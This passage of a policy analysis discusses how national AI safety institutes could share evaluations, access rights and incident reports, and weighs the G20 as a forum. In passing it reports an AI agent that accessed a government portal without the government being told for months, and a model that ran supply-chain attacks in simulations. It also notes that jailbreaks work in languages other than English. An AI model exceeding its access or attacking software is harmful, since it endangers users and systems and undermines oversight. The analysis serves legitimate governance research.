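Kenya is the only one of the ten members that is not a rich country or a group of mostly rich countries. It has about 5% of the members' combined population and no working institute.

Rich members can argue that a technical group should consist of countries that can do the technical work. Adding dozens of countries without testers would also slow consensus. The argument is fair for tests of the largest closed models, which need scarce specialists and the developer's consent.

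The argument is less convincing for open models, which many people in poorer countries are likely to use because they are cheap. The UK institute's full attack simulation cost about $1.19 per attempt with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so the cost of computing is hardly the obstacle. These countries lack trained staff, and the Network could help by lending some. Its members would benefit too, because their own exercises found that safeguards were often weaker outside English, and someone in London can use a jailbreak that works in Swahili.

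Poorer countries have more of a voice at the United Nations, which has a scientific panel of 40 experts and in July 2026 held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where every government can speak. But neither the panel nor the dialogue runs a laboratory that can test a frontier model, so these countries can discuss the evidence without much say in which evidence anyone collects.

### What each remedy would fix

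Proposals for reform address different failures, though they tend to be presented as ways to strengthen cooperation in general. Only one would have directly prevented the interruption in September 2026.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Would it have helped in September 2026? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered membership | Exclusion of China, India and poorer countries | No | Outer members may resent their status |
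| Mutual recognition of tests | Repeated tests and too little time | Only if Britain could see and trust the American results | Institutes still get different scores |
| Secure sharing of results | Commercial and official secrecy | Partly, by passing on American findings | Developers and governments must both consent |
| Access rights agreed between allies | Control by one government, and sudden changes of policy | Yes, if the agreement bound the White House | Washington has little reason to bind itself |

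#### Tiered membership

Under tiered membership, a wide outer group would work on published methods, languages and accident reports. A smaller inner group with secure facilities would share confidential findings. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system, has a similar structure, with 24 member countries and regional groups through which it consults about 70 other jurisdictions.

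This would give China and India a place without showing them classified tests. In a sense the inner group already exists, since Britain and the United States assessed Kimi K3 by themselves. If the group were formal, other countries would at least know what they had to do to join. But the inner members would control the most valuable information, as with any club good, and they might keep raising the entry requirements.

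#### Mutual recognition

If ten institutes each wanted two weeks with a new model and took turns, they would need 20 weeks, longer than any developer would wait. Under mutual recognition, one institute's test would count for the others. The EU and the United States already rely on each other's inspections of drug factories in this way.

Countries would find it harder to recognise each other's AI tests than each other's drug inspections, for two reasons. Drug inspectors check a factory against a written standard, while the institutes are still working out theirs. In the Network's first exercise, British and American teams tested the same model and got reading scores that differed by 9.4 points. Most institutes also don't approve anything, so there is no formal decision for another country to recognise. For now, a more modest arrangement would be to divide the work. One institute could test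 how much models help with biology and another could test hacking, and each would give the others enough detail to check a sample of its results.

#### Secure sharing

Sharing findings requires less trust than recognition, because the recipient can judge them for itself. The institutes could write permission to share findings into their access agreements, so that a developer knew from the start which partners would see a serious one. They could also agree on a short standard warning that gave the type of danger, its severity and whether the developer had fixed it, without describing the attack.

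In September, American testers could have sent London such a warning about Mythos 5.1 even though the model stayed in the United States. The warning would have been much less useful than a British test, but better than nothing. Sharing warnings is harder when the recipient is a regulator, because a developer will object to sending the AI Office anything that could lead to a fine. The EU could have ENISA receive the warnings instead, or legally bar the AI Office's safety unit from passing them to the office's enforcement staff except in an emergency.

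#### Access rights between allies

Only an agreement between governments deals with the second permission. The US would promise not to stop American developers from sharing models with a named allied institute, and might also promise a minimum testing period. Britain would promise to protect the models and to send back its findings.

An agreement between Britain and the United States offers a partial precedent. Since October 2022, it has let authorities in each country send certain demands for data in serious criminal cases directly to companies in the other. Legislators in both countries had to change the law first, which suggests that this can be done when both sides want something. The United States also wanted data from abroad, but it has less to gain from a similar agreement on AI because Britain has no frontier developer of the same rank as the American ones.

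Even a weak agreement could help if it required notice before access ended. With a 90-day notice period, a request on 24 September would not have taken effect until 23 December, and the White House had reportedly changed its mind by 11 October. A president determined to end British access could still do so, but there would be time to reverse a hasty decision.

Britain's clause on inspecting foreign AI companies cannot replace such an agreement, because an American developer facing conflicting demands from the two governments would probably obey the US government.

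Secure sharing is the best place to start, because it needs no new treaty and could save time in the next dispute. Access rights would help more, but they depend on the government least likely to agree to them.

### Burnham's plan for the G20

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. Burnham told the United Nations in September 2026 that he would use it to pursue common international safety standards, according to Butcher. On 30 November, after reading the warning from the UK institute's directors to MPs, he called for a G20 agreement on human control of AI, transparency and independent verification of how companies develop it.

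The G20 has one clear advantage over the Network, which is its broader membership. Eight of the Network's ten members belong to it, and so do China, India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. It therefore includes both countries that are home to the leading developers. Of the Network's other two members, Kenya is represented through the African Union, and the host can invite Singapore as a guest.

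Two of Burnham's three principles should be fairly easy to agree on, because the G20 has already endorsed similar ones. At Osaka in 2019, its members adopted non-binding AI principles that covered human-centred values and transparency. Both China and the United States, then under Trump, accepted the text. The G20 principles had no visible effect on how developers tested their models. Burnham's remaining principle, independent verification, is new, and it is the only one that would require a company to give outsiders access.

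The most important governments also have the strongest reasons to resist this part. The American position was clear before Burnham spoke. Trump said in September that AI should be left "exactly where it is" (Gold, 2026, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*), and he has favoured a voluntary accord among companies. A year earlier, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. Since then the administration has started to demand that developers report incidents, so it does not oppose all rules.

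Gold observes that even Xi's stance contrasts with Trump's. China has called for international governance of AI and in 2025 proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation, headquartered in Shanghai. China is therefore likely to sign general principles. It is much less clear whether Beijing would let foreign experts verify what happens inside Chinese laboratories, particularly if American laboratories remained closed to inspection.

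Smaller countries have been more encouraging. Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, has backed independent tests of AI models against agreed thresholds before release, which goes further than Burnham's principles. But Costa Rica is not in the G20 and has no frontier developer to verify. Chatham House's view that Britain needs both Washington and Beijing still describes the problem well.

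The G20 works by consensus, and its declarations are not binding. Members have sometimes proceeded without American agreement. In 2017 the other leaders reaffirmed the Paris climate agreement while noting the US decision to leave it, and in 2025 they adopted a declaration in Johannesburg while the United States boycotted the summit. The same method would work poorly for AI because, although the other 20 members can cut their own emissions without the United States, they need its cooperation to verify how American models are developed.

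A narrower request might have a better chance. Burnham could ask members to report serious incidents that cross borders and to name an office to receive the reports. The Trump administration already wants this information from companies. Other governments have a clear interest in it too: Australia did not hear from OpenAI until September about an agent that had accessed a government portal in June. Reporting would not verify anything about a model before release, but officials could check in 2028 whether members had done this.

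### The case for testing separately

Some of the duplication that coordination is supposed to remove is useful. In the Network's first exercise, Singapore's team caught an error in how its software extracted answers only because two other teams had run the same test. If the members had divided the tests to save time, that error would have gone into a report.

A simple calculation shows how much extra testers might add. Suppose each institute has a 30% chance of missing a serious fault in a model. If three institutes test it and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three miss the fault is:

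0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%

In practice, the institutes' mistakes are related because many of them use the same software, Inspect, and often the same tasks and limits. If they all make the same mistake, three tests are no better than one and the chance stays at 30%. Common standards make scores easier to compare but push the true chance towards 30%. The Network could reduce this problem by having at least one institute design its own test for each major danger instead of reusing the shared one.

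Separate institutes can also keep working when one government stops publishing or loses interest. The UK institute kept publishing results on leading American models after US CAISI had apparently stopped. On 29 September, during the dispute over access, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reported the institute's results on the OpenAI model's attacks on simulated open-source projects. Anyone relying only on public American reports would not have had this evidence.

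In May, Olson (2026) argued in *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills* that Britain was better placed than the United States to oversee AI. Four months later, the White House showed the weakness in that argument. British testers may be more independent of the American government than US CAISI is, but they still needed the American government's permission to see a new model. If ten institutes all depend on the same permission, they can all lose access at once.

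Institutes in Britain, Germany or Japan can download open-weight models and test them without permission for as long as they like, whatever the US government decides. The American review process covers only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), so it leaves out many of the strongest Chinese systems and the open models that Meta and Nvidia are developing.

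However, separate testing strains the institutes' staff. Koopman wrote that several members of the UK institute's staff had reportedly been signed off work with stress by September. Every new institute also competes for the same few specialists. Repeating a routine maths test in ten countries wastes their time, but a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is worth repeating, because a single team's mistake could lead to many deaths.
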